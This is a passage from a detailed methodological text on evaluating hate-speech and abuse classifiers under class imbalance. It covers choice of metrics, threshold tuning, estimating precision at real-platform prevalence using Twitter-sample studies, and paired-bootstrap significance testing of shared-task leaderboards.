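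Opitz and Burst prove that the harmonic mean of averaged precision and averaged recall is never lower than the average of the class F1 scores, and can exceed it by nearly 0.5. They recommend the average of the class F1 scores because the other formula inflates the scores of systems that lean heavily towards one kind of error. This matters for abuse detection, where cautious systems are common. The logistic regression of Guest and colleagues would have a macro F1 of 0.54 on the recommended formula and 0.67 on the other. Opitz also quotes a team in a 2023 shared task that had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula.

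### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on each class. The constructed system catches 60% of abusive posts and correctly passes 94.8% of harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.774. Any system that ignores the content of posts has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, whether it flags nothing, everything or a random share.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the reference labels and the system's labels:

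MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(flagged × passed × abusive × harmless)

Here TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and negatives, FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and negatives, and the four factors under the root are the row and column totals of the confusion matrix. The constructed system scores 0.50, random flagging scores about 0, and a perfect system scores 1. For the do-nothing system the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined, but Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that the widely used software library scikit-learn reports it as 0.

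Unlike F1, MCC doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, swapping the classes changes F1 from 0.727 to 0.984, while MCC stays at 0.715.

The next table shows how the scores change with prevalence if the constructed system keeps the same recall on each class. Figures in parentheses are for the do-nothing system.

| Score | 1% abusive | 8% abusive | 24% abusive | 50% abusive |
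|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.92) | 0.86 (0.76) | 0.77 (0.50) |
| Weighted F1 | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.77 (0.33) |
| Macro F1 | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.48) | 0.80 (0.43) | 0.77 (0.33) |
| Positive-class F1 | 0.18 (0) | 0.55 (0) | 0.68 (0) | 0.73 (0) |
| MCC | 0.23 (none) | 0.50 (none) | 0.60 (none) | 0.58 (none) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 (0.50) | 0.77 (0.50) | 0.77 (0.50) | 0.77 (0.50) |

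Opitz compared accuracy, macro precision, macro recall, both kinds of macro F1, weighted F1, kappa and MCC. Of these, only macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is unaffected by prevalence. Rescaling the confusion matrix so that all classes are the same size, as in the 50% column, removes the effect from the others and turns accuracy into balanced accuracy. Unlike discarding harmless test posts, rescaling loses no data if the paper also publishes the original matrix.

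Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, which is also a weakness. At 1% prevalence, nine out of ten of the constructed system's flags are false alarms, yet its balanced accuracy is still 0.77. That score helps to compare systems tested on different corpora, but it would mislead a moderator who has to act on the flags. Similarly, in Guest and colleagues' BERT models, class weights raise balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 but lower MCC from 0.42 to 0.38.

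Collot and colleagues argue for using balanced accuracy to choose an automatic judge that will estimate how often different language models break a rule. They compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B finds 47 with 69. Judge B has higher accuracy, positive-class F1 and macro F1, but judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

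They argue that a judge shrinks the true difference between two models by a fixed factor, its recall minus its false-alarm rate. If one model breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, judge A will measure a gap of 6.1 points on average, and judge B 4.9. Balanced accuracy always ranks judges by this factor. In simulations, it picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 62% for positive-class F1.

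The argument leaves out sampling noise. Judge A flags more items, so its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Dividing each judge's factor by the standard deviation of its flags gives 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so the two would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between models when violations are this rare. The simulations include sampling noise, but they drew the judges' error rates from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. For a moderator, the choice between the judges depends on whether finding 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms.

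### Scores for a ranking

Many systems give each post a score, such as a probability of abuse, and flag posts that score above a threshold. AUROC and average precision measure how well those scores rank the posts, without requiring a threshold.

Suppose a system ranks ten posts from most to least likely to be abusive, and the two abusive ones come second and sixth. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of pairs of one abusive and one harmless post in which the abusive post ranks higher. Here that is 11 of 16 pairs, or 0.69. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each abusive post's rank. Precision is 1/2 at the second place and 2/6 at the sixth, so average precision is 0.42.

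Replacing each harmless post with ten copies of itself moves the abusive posts to places 11 and 42 and lowers average precision to 0.07. AUROC is still 0.69, because the share of correctly ordered pairs has not changed. In a larger version of this test, Baygin and colleagues reduced prevalence from 50% to 1%. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while AUROC stayed at 0.866. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also reports nearly flat AUROC across prevalences for six models, apart from small fluctuations when the positive class was extremely rare.

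A system that gives every post the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 and an average precision equal to the proportion of posts that are abusive. An average precision of 0.32 is therefore far better than chance if 1% of posts are abusive, but worse than chance if half of them are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives an example with a rare positive class in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

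McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion, which researchers often draw from such examples, that average precision is the better score for rare classes. Average precision estimates AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they prove that AUROC and AUPRC differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most, and that rarity alone does not make either one better.

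The list of ten posts illustrates their result. Moving the first abusive post from second to first raises AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75 and average precision from 0.42 to 0.67. Moving the other abusive post from sixth to fifth raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises average precision only to 0.45. Average precision therefore suits moderators who read only the top of a queue. If the aim is to find abuse that a system rates as harmless, mistakes far down the list matter more.

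McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing systems by average precision can favour groups in which the positive label is more common. In their simulations, improving a model by average precision helped a group with 5% positives much more than one with 1%. In real datasets, the evidence for this effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when they differed a lot. A corpus that mixes common abuse of women with rarer abuse of a small minority could have this problem, so publishing separate ranking scores for each target group would be sensible.

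AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve both need fine-grained output, which language models don't give when they answer with a label or a rating from 1 to 7. If a system gives only labels, its AUROC is just its balanced accuracy. With coarse ratings, the area under the precision-recall curve can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Baygin and colleagues rounded their scores to seven values and got an area of 0.230 with the usual step-by-step method and 0.412 by drawing straight lines between the points of the curve. Before rounding, the two methods had agreed to within 0.001.

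### Where to put the threshold

Accuracy, MCC and all versions of F1 depend on the threshold. Software usually sets it at 0.5, which is rarely the best choice for F1.

F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of flagged posts plus the number of abusive posts. Flagging one more post, with probability *s* of being abusive, adds on average 2*s* to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if *s* is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves more generally that if a system's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half of the best F1 it can reach. The best threshold is therefore never above 0.5, and for a system with a best F1 of 0.55 it is 0.275.

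By their result, a system that has learned nothing and gives every post a probability of 0.08 maximises its F1 by flagging all 1,000 posts, which scores 0.15. When researchers tune thresholds for macro F1 over many rare categories, a system may therefore flag every post for a category it can't recognise at all.

Researchers should choose the threshold on validation data. Adjusting it can raise F1 considerably. On an artificial dataset with a rare class, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a best F1 of 0.580 without adjustment and 0.675 with it.

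A tuned threshold works only if the validation set and the test set contain similar shares of abuse. Suppose the constructed system's scores follow one bell curve for abusive posts and another for harmless ones, and that at one threshold it makes 48 catches and 48 false alarms, as before. The table shows its results on the 1,000-post test set at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Caught, of 80 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
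|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5, with accurate probabilities | 29 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Tuned for F1 on validation data with 8% abuse | 45 | 39 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Tuned for F1 on validation data with 24% abuse | 59 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Tuned for F1 on validation data with 50% abuse | 70 | 207 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

The ranking is the same in every row, with an AUROC of 0.91, but F1 ranges from 0.39 to 0.55 because of the threshold, the only thing that differs. A threshold tuned on data where abuse is common is too low where abuse is rare, because most of the extra posts it flags are harmless. Anyone who oversamples abusive posts in the validation set as well as the training set can easily make this mistake.

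If the builder knows both prevalences, they can correct the probabilities by multiplying each post's odds of abuse by the odds in the test set and dividing by the odds in the validation set. If 24% of validation posts and 8% of test posts are abusive, a probability of 0.50 drops to 0.22. The correction assumes that abusive posts look alike in both sets, and that harmless posts do too. Without the correction, the best threshold can shift greatly. In the simulated forecasts of *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the best threshold for F1 moved from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the events being forecast became rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million.

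The threshold that gives the best F1 may not be the best one for the intended use. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting the threshold on 2,000 simulated cases, a tenth of them positive. Tuning for F1 gave the highest F1 on the test set (0.738, against 0.695 for the default). But when each missed case was counted as 20 false alarms, it also gave the highest error total of the five, equivalent to 474 false alarms per 1,000 cases. A threshold set to catch at least 95% of positives reduced that total to 274, though its F1 was only 0.515.

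### A procedure

Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* that there is no standard score for rare classes. Results from older work on abuse are especially hard to compare. For example, the survey by Mishra and colleagues includes an accuracy of 96% on messages of which 32% were insulting, and an AUROC of 0.80 on comments of which 5.9% were hateful.

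1. **Choose the score from the use, and say why.** Opitz read 42 overview papers from shared tasks and found that 31 gave no argument for their score or only appealed to custom. Positive-class F1 is reasonable if misses and false alarms matter about equally. If they don't, a variant can weight recall or precision more heavily. On F2, which favours recall, the weighted BERT model of Guest and colleagues beats the unweighted one by 0.47 to 0.34. On F0.5, which favours precision, it loses by 0.40 to 0.54. Average precision suits a queue that moderators read from the top, and balanced accuracy or AUROC suits comparisons between corpora with different prevalences. No score chosen this way replaces an estimate of performance at the platform's own prevalence.

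2. **Report the trivial baselines beside the system.** For the constructed test set, these are an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.48 for flagging nothing, a positive-class F1 of 0.15 for flagging everything, and an average precision of about 0.08 for a random ranking. Flagging a random 8% of posts gets a macro F1 of about 0.50, slightly more than flagging nothing.

3. **Give precision and recall for each class, with counts.** "Recall 0.60 (48 of 80)" tells a reader how little data the figure rests on. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.70. Opitz points out another advantage of recall. If a new set of posts has a known prevalence, the recall on each class is enough to estimate precision there, but precision on the old set can't be converted into recall on the new one.

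4. **Publish the confusion matrix, the threshold and how it was chosen.** Every score in this section except AUROC and average precision follows from the four cells, and those two need only the system's score for each post. The matrix also exposes mistakes. Accuracy, for example, must lie between the recall of the abusive class and that of the harmless class. Baygin and colleagues use the example of a paper that reports 0.90 and 0.92 for the two recalls and 0.95 for accuracy. No single confusion matrix can produce those three numbers, although each looks plausible on its own.

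## Estimating performance on posts as they occur on a platform

The constructed system has a precision of 0.50 on a test set in which 8% of posts are abusive. On a whole platform, usually fewer than 1% of posts are abusive, so most of the system's flags there would be false alarms. Anyone with the confusion matrix can estimate how many, if the system's error rates are the same on the platform as on the test set.

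### Precision at another prevalence

Suppose a share *p* of posts is abusive. A system with recall *r* correctly flags r × p of all posts. If it also flags a share *f* of the harmless posts (its false-positive rate), its false alarms make up f × (1 − p) of all posts. Precision is therefore:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

For the constructed system, *r* is 0.60 and *f* is 5.2%.

| Prevalence | Abusive posts caught, per million posts | False alarms, per million posts | Precision |
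|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 26,000 | 0.92 |
| 8% | 48,000 | 48,000 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 52,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.29% | 1,740 | 52,000 | 0.03 |

The last row uses the average share of hateful tweets in a 2026 study of Twitter, described below. When the share of abusive posts falls from 8% to 0.29%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all posts are harmless in both cases, but there is far less abuse to catch.

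*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an equivalent formula that starts from counts. It multiplies the true positives by the ratio of the platform's abuse prevalence to the test set's, and the false positives by the corresponding ratio for harmless posts. For the constructed system at 0.29% prevalence, the 48 true positives become 1.7 and the 48 false positives become 52, which again gives a precision of 0.03. Applying the same weights to every post in a ranked list adjusts average precision.

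To reach a precision of 0.50 at 0.29% prevalence with the same recall, the system would need a false-positive rate of 0.17%, a thirtieth of its current rate. A test set with 920 harmless posts is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the system flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.33% (at 95% confidence), which would give a precision of only 0.35 on the platform.

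### Do the error rates stay the same?

The formula works well when the rates hold. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) uses financial data, for which official calendars show which events happened. Its detector looked for sudden price moves to find the dates of economic announcements. Precision was 1.00 on the US central bank's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, and 0.91 on the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had one. The average of the two is about 0.955, but on a set of business days with a prevalence of 10.5%, precision was only 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicted.

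Huang and colleagues used the detector's recall on those same business days, which a user would not normally know. If they had used its recall on either of the other two sets, the formula would still have given between 0.18 and 0.23. The detector's false-positive rate was 36%, but nobody could have measured that on the meeting dates, because they included no false events.

In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained a system to recognise languages so that they could collect web text in rare ones. Its median F1 on held-out test data was above 0.96, but for many rare languages only around 5% of the collected text was in the right language. This was partly because those languages are rare on the web, and partly because the web contains kinds of text that the test data lacked. For example, half of the text labelled as Oromo was English that used the word "essay"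 at least three times. The system misclassified it because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo.

An abuse classifier's false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmless posts in the test set, because the classifier flags some kinds more often than others. Suppose 80 of the constructed system's 920 harmless test posts are offensive but not abusive, and the system flags 28 of those and 20 of the other 840. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users and found 1.6% offensive and 0.16% hateful. On a platform with that share of offensive posts, the system's false-positive rate would fall from 5.2% to 2.9%, and its precision at 0.29% prevalence would be 0.06 instead of 0.03. A test set with too few offensive posts would instead make the false-positive rate look too low and the precision too high.

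Vocabulary also differs between places. In the Nigerian study, a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase for "how are you" because one word in the phrase is spelled like an antisemitic slur. Recall is also unstable, since a system that learned mostly from racist posts may miss abuse aimed at other groups.

### HateDay: a random sample of one day

*NaijaHate* covered one country, and its random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 240,000 tweets. They started from all 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours from 21 September 2022, which other researchers had collected about ten minutes after posting. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and for each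 of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following detailed guidelines, and the majority label was kept. Each group first practised on batches of 100 posts from older hate speech corpora until its Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the random tweets, but this is weak evidence of annotation quality because nearly all of those tweets were neutral.

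On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tonneau and colleagues ran public classifiers and two small language models on these tweets, on older academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test classifiers.

| Test data | Average precision, mean over models and samples |
|---|---|
| HateCheck | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay's random tweets | 9.4% |

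No model reached precision and recall both above 0.5 on any of the twelve random samples, at any threshold. The best F1 was 0.47, for India.

Part of the drop in average precision comes from the lower prevalence of abusive posts. English academic datasets are about 31% hateful, according to *NaijaHate*. If the constructed system kept the two bell curves of scores assumed in the previous section, its ability to tell abusive posts from harmless ones would not change, but its average precision would be 0.83 at 31% prevalence and 0.18 at 0.7%.

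Random tweets may be easier to rank than the posts in academic datasets. Perspective, the public scoring tool, had an average precision of 0.53 or 0.59 on the English academic data (the paper gives both figures). Bell curves fitted to those figures would predict an average precision of about 0.02 on the English random sample, where 0.4% of tweets are hateful, but Perspective scored 0.10. This is probably because dataset builders pick harmless posts that resemble abuse, while most random tweets look nothing like it.

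The formula doesn't account for the causes of the remaining errors. Offensive tweets were 2.5 (French) to 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, and they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Other high-scored tweets quoted hate speech to report it, or were replies that might be hateful but made no sense without the conversation. In ten of the twelve samples, attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that models ranked too low. Older datasets contain few such attacks. Detection was better where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (correlation 0.76 over the twelve samples), although with so few samples this could partly reflect other differences between languages.

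A curated test set can also choose the wrong system. In *NaijaHate*, the models kept roughly the same order on random tweets as on the other test sets, perhaps because the same team had labelled all the data. In HateDay the order sometimes reversed:

| | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, best open-source model on academic data | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Spanish, Perspective | 0.51 | 0.34 |
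| Indonesian, open-source model | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Indonesian, Perspective | 0.66 | 0.11 |

Some open-source models had probably trained on part of the academic data, which would explain scores like 0.90. The scores on random tweets are imprecise because each sample contains so few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample has 31, and the interval around Perspective's Indonesian score runs from about 0.05 to 0.17.

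### The 2026 audit

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from the same day of Twitter. For each of the twelve languages and countries, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a probability proportional to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes). They mainly wanted to check whether Twitter enforced its own rules, and found that 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

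Across the eight languages, 0.29% of the random tweets were hateful. Fleiss' kappa for the three labels was 0.50, although the annotators had reached an alpha of 0.7 in training on older corpora, where hate is more common and such coefficients tend to be higher. The first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected labels where necessary. In one breakdown of 423 hateful tweets, all three annotators had called 103 hateful and only one annotator had called 169 hateful. So the label on those 169 came from a later discussion or from the first author. The review did not cover hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

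Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, giving it a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. It had high recall but very low precision in every language. The prompt asked it to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate, which may have encouraged over-flagging. Newer models may do better, but because hateful tweets are so rare, a false-positive rate of even 1% would produce more than three false alarms for each hateful tweet on the platform.

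### Why the two prevalence figures differ

HateDay's 0.7% and the audit's 0.29% describe the same platform on the same day.

| | HateDay | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

Different definitions of hate account for much of the gap. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling Green politicians vermin, and these made up 66% of the hateful German tweets. The audit followed Twitter's policy, which protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender and doesn't list political groups. Removing political hate would lower the German figure from 1.0% to about 0.34%, close to the audit's.

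However, politics can't explain the Indian figure. Religious hate, which both definitions include, was 41% of Indian hate in HateDay, or 0.7% of all tweets, which is more than the audit's total. The first author's corrections probably removed some of the religious hate.

HateDay's average gives equal weight to eight languages and four countries, while the audit's headline figure covers only the languages. This difference matters little because the audit's four countries average 0.27%. Weighting the languages by tweet volume lowers the audit's figure to 0.23%, because English has many tweets and relatively little hate.

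A prevalence figure is usable only with the definition used to measure it. The constructed system would have a precision of 0.075 at a prevalence of 0.7%, and 0.03 at 0.29%. *NaijaHate* lists earlier estimates for large platforms that range from 0.003% to 0.7%, so an estimate of performance on a platform should cover a range of prevalences unless someone has measured the relevant one.

### Why a poor classifier can still sort posts for review

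In the audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets that the best conventional classifier for each language scored highest. That is good ranking, but only about one tweet in 345 on the platform is hateful, so a platform that automatically deleted the top 3.2% would remove about 21 permissible tweets for each hateful one. A moderator reading those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

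The HateDay paper gives a formula for the workload:

share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

At 0.29% prevalence, the constructed system has to flag 0.60 × 0.0029 / 0.032, or 5.4%, of all posts to find 60% of the abuse. In *NaijaHate*, the best models reached the same recall with 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, but needed ten times as many to reach 76%. In HateDay, reviewing 1% of tweets found 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Finding more than 80% required reviewing at least 10%, which is 5.1 million tweets a day for English.

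Ranking tweets by likely harm reduces the number that moderators need to review. Two thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit's random samples had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of all engagement with hate. The audit therefore simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hatefulness with early engagement. It assumed three reviewers per tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets regardless of engagement would cost 16.6%.

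The first of these figures is probably too low, because the simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented. A platform can't prevent likes that it has already used to choose the tweet.

### Estimating field performance from a skewed test set

1. Find a prevalence measured on random posts from the platform under the test set's definition. If there is none, use a low and a high value, such as 0.1% and 1%.
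2. Take recall and the false-positive rate from the test set, at the threshold that the system will use on the platform.
3. Calculate the false-positive rate separately for offensive posts, posts that quote abuse and ordinary posts, then average these rates in the proportions found on the platform.
4. Convert to precision, and carry the uncertainty through. For the constructed system at 0.29%, sampling error alone puts precision between about 0.02 and 0.04.
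5. State how many posts the system would flag per million, since that determines the moderators' workload.

The result is a forecast of performance on the platform. Researchers need to label a random sample of the platform's posts if the test set contains only posts selected by keywords, because its false-positive rate then gives no information about ordinary posts. They also need one if the test posts come from another platform or language, or if the false-positive rate is too small for the test set to measure.

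The system's own flags can't replace the sample for estimating prevalence, because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the estimate. At 0.29% prevalence, the constructed system would flag 5.4% of posts. Subtracting the expected false alarms would give a prevalence of 0.68% if the false-positive rate were assumed to be 5.0% instead of 5.2%.

Precision is cheap to measure because it requires labels only for a random sample of flagged posts. Measuring recall costs more because abusive posts are rare. At 0.29% prevalence, a random sample of 30,000 posts contains about 87 abusive ones, enough to estimate a recall of 0.60 to within ten percentage points. Labeling that sample would cost about $16,000 at the crowd-work rate used earlier.

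Sampling posts with unequal probabilities makes better use of a labeling budget. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's method, which draws posts with a probability that rises with their views and with a model's risk score. The method then divides each sampled post's contribution by that probability. Posts with low risk scores still have some chance of selection, so a poor model widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

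In a simpler version, suppose the makers of the constructed system label 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged posts from a million. They would expect to find about 75 abusive posts, compared with 29 in a random sample of 10,000. But only about ten of the 75 would come from the unflagged posts, and the estimate of recall depends heavily on those ten.

Label errors matter more at this scale than anywhere else. Pinterest has a language model label the sample, and Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. They correct for this with

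true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

where *r* and *f* are now the labeller's recall and false-positive rate. In their example, with a recall of 0.90, a measured 0.19% becomes 0.10%. They estimate both rates on posts drawn in the same way as the main sample, because risky or widely seen posts may be harder to label than a convenient set of test cases. In production they apply the correction once *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

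Pinterest and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both measure the share of views that went to violating content. Meta does so because a post may be seen a million times or not at all. Researchers with view counts can likewise weight recall by views, so that missing a widely seen post lowers a system's score more than missing one that nobody saw.

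## Comparing systems in a shared task

A shared task ends with a leaderboard that ranks each run, or set of predictions, by the official score. Papers then cite a system's rank as evidence that its method works better than others. Whether the rank supports this claim depends on how many test posts separate the runs, which score the organisers chose, and how closely the test posts resemble the ones the teams trained on.

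### How much a small test set can show

The test set has only 80 abusive posts, so the 95% interval for the constructed system's recall of 0.60 runs from about 0.49 to 0.71, and the interval for its F1 of 0.545 runs from about 0.45 to 0.63.

Suppose that a rival system labels the same 1,000 posts:

| | Both right | Only the constructed system right | Only the rival right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
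| Abusive posts (80) | 44 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Harmless posts (920) | 860 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The rival system catches 52 abusive posts and raises 48 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.578. It would rank above the constructed system, with an F1 0.032 higher, because it catches four more abusive posts.

The intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely, but that is a poor test of whether the systems differ. Both systems labelled the same posts, so both score higher if the test set happens to contain a lot of easy abuse. This shared variation widens each system's interval but has little effect on the difference between their scores.

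### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap described earlier for agreement coefficients also works for scores. The paired version removes most of the shared luck by scoring both systems on the same redrawn posts:

1. Redraw the test posts, keeping each one together with its reference label and both systems' predictions.
2. Calculate both F1 scores on the redrawn posts and subtract one from the other.
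3. After several thousand repetitions, report the middle 95% of the differences. If that range includes zero, the test set doesn't settle which system is better.

The rival leads by 0.032, with a range from about −0.03 to 0.09, and it scores lower in roughly 15% of the draws. Treating the two scores as independent would make the range twice as wide. If both systems kept the same error rates, the test set would need about 3,700 posts, 300 of them abusive, for the bottom of the range to reach zero.

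Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, apply this method to eight competitions, drawing 10,000 samples each time. In one of their examples, a task on Spanish tweets about vaccination, the winner's interval (0.773 to 0.844) overlapped the third-placed run's (0.699 to 0.781). But the paired interval for the difference (0.021 to 0.115) was entirely above zero, so the winner was better.

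They also calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if the leader were not really better. To estimate it, they count how often a redrawn difference is more than twice the observed lead. The redrawn differences centre on the observed lead, not on zero, so a difference that large means chance has added more than the whole lead. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

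### Correcting for many comparisons

If a winner is compared with nine equally good systems at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result is 37%. Three common corrections raise the p-values to allow for this:

- **Bonferroni** multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection against any false result as Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences.
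- **Benjamini-Hochberg** multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and divides it by its place in the sorted list. It limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones, which is a weaker guarantee.

The Basque half of the vaccination task had five runs, so its winner faced four comparisons:

| Winner compared with | Lead | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
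|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.812 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Third place | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| Fourth place | 0.148 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Fifth place | 0.231 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The corrections don't change any conclusion in this table, because each lead was either very large or too small even before correction. They matter most when many systems have similar scores.

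### Four abuse competitions retested

Four of the eight competitions concern abuse. EXIST 2021 covered sexist posts from Twitter and Gab, MEX-A3T aggressive tweets in Mexican Spanish, MeOffendEs offensive tweets in Mexican Spanish, and DETOXIS toxic Spanish comments on news articles about immigration. The last column gives the number of systems that Nava-Muñoz and colleagues could not distinguish from the winner, first without correction and then with the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, in that order.

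| Task | Test posts | Entries compared | Winner's score | Lead over the middle entry | Tied with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST 2021, English | 2,208 | 10 | accuracy 0.777 | 0.011 | 5 / 9 / 9 / 9 |
| EXIST 2021, Spanish | 2,160 | 10 | accuracy 0.795 | 0.016 | 3 / 7 / 7 / 4 |
| EXIST 2021, both languages | 4,368 | 31 | accuracy 0.781 | 0.029 | 4 / 9 / 7 / 5 |
| MEX-A3T 2019 | 3,156 | 25 | F1 0.480 | 0.098 | 3 / 7 / 4 / 3 |
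| MeOffendEs 2021 | 2,182 | 10 | F1 0.715 | 0.078 | 1 / 2 / 2 / 1 |
| DETOXIS 2021 | 891 | 31 | F1 0.646 | 0.223 | 0 / 3 / 0 / 0 |

In the English part of EXIST 2021, all nine other systems were statistically tied with the winner after any correction for multiple comparisons. Even without a correction, 41 of the 45 possible pairs were tied, so the order below first place was also uncertain. The winner's lead over the middle of the table was about 24 posts out of 2,208.

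DETOXIS had the smallest test set and the clearest winner. Its systems differed so much that 891 comments were enough to separate them, and only the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by 30 here, left any ties. How large a test set needs to be therefore depends on how much the systems differ.

These counts depend on which runs the analysis included. For EXIST 2021, it included only the top ten systems in each language, whose scores are bound to be close. For MEX-A3T, it included every run, so some of the runs tied with the winner may come from the winning team. A tie means only that the test set cannot separate two systems. The systems may still differ by a point or two, which a larger test set might show.

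The bootstrap accounts only for variation from the choice of test posts. It ignores errors in the reference labels and randomness in training, even though retraining the same model from a different random starting point can move it up or down a place in the ranking.

### How few posts separate the leaders

Few organisers publish these tests, but a reader can often convert a lead in score into a number of test entries. In EDOS, Kirk and colleagues report macro F1 scores of 0.8746 for the winner and 0.8740 for the next two systems. If the winner flagged about as many entries as were sexist, it made about 370 errors on the 4,000 test entries and led by about two entries. By the estimate given earlier, at least 39 or so of the test set's reference labels are probably wrong.

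The winner's score has a 95% interval of about ±0.012. The margin of error for the difference between two leading systems depends on how often they disagree. The ten best systems shared 162 errors, so two of them with 370 errors each can differ on at most about 410 entries. In that extreme case, a lead of less than 0.014 could be due to chance, and with fewer disagreements the margin would be smaller. The top quarter of the 84 teams all scored within 0.021 of the winner, so much of their order is probably arbitrary. The median team beat the organisers' best baseline, a fine-tuned transformer that scored 0.8235, by only 0.009.

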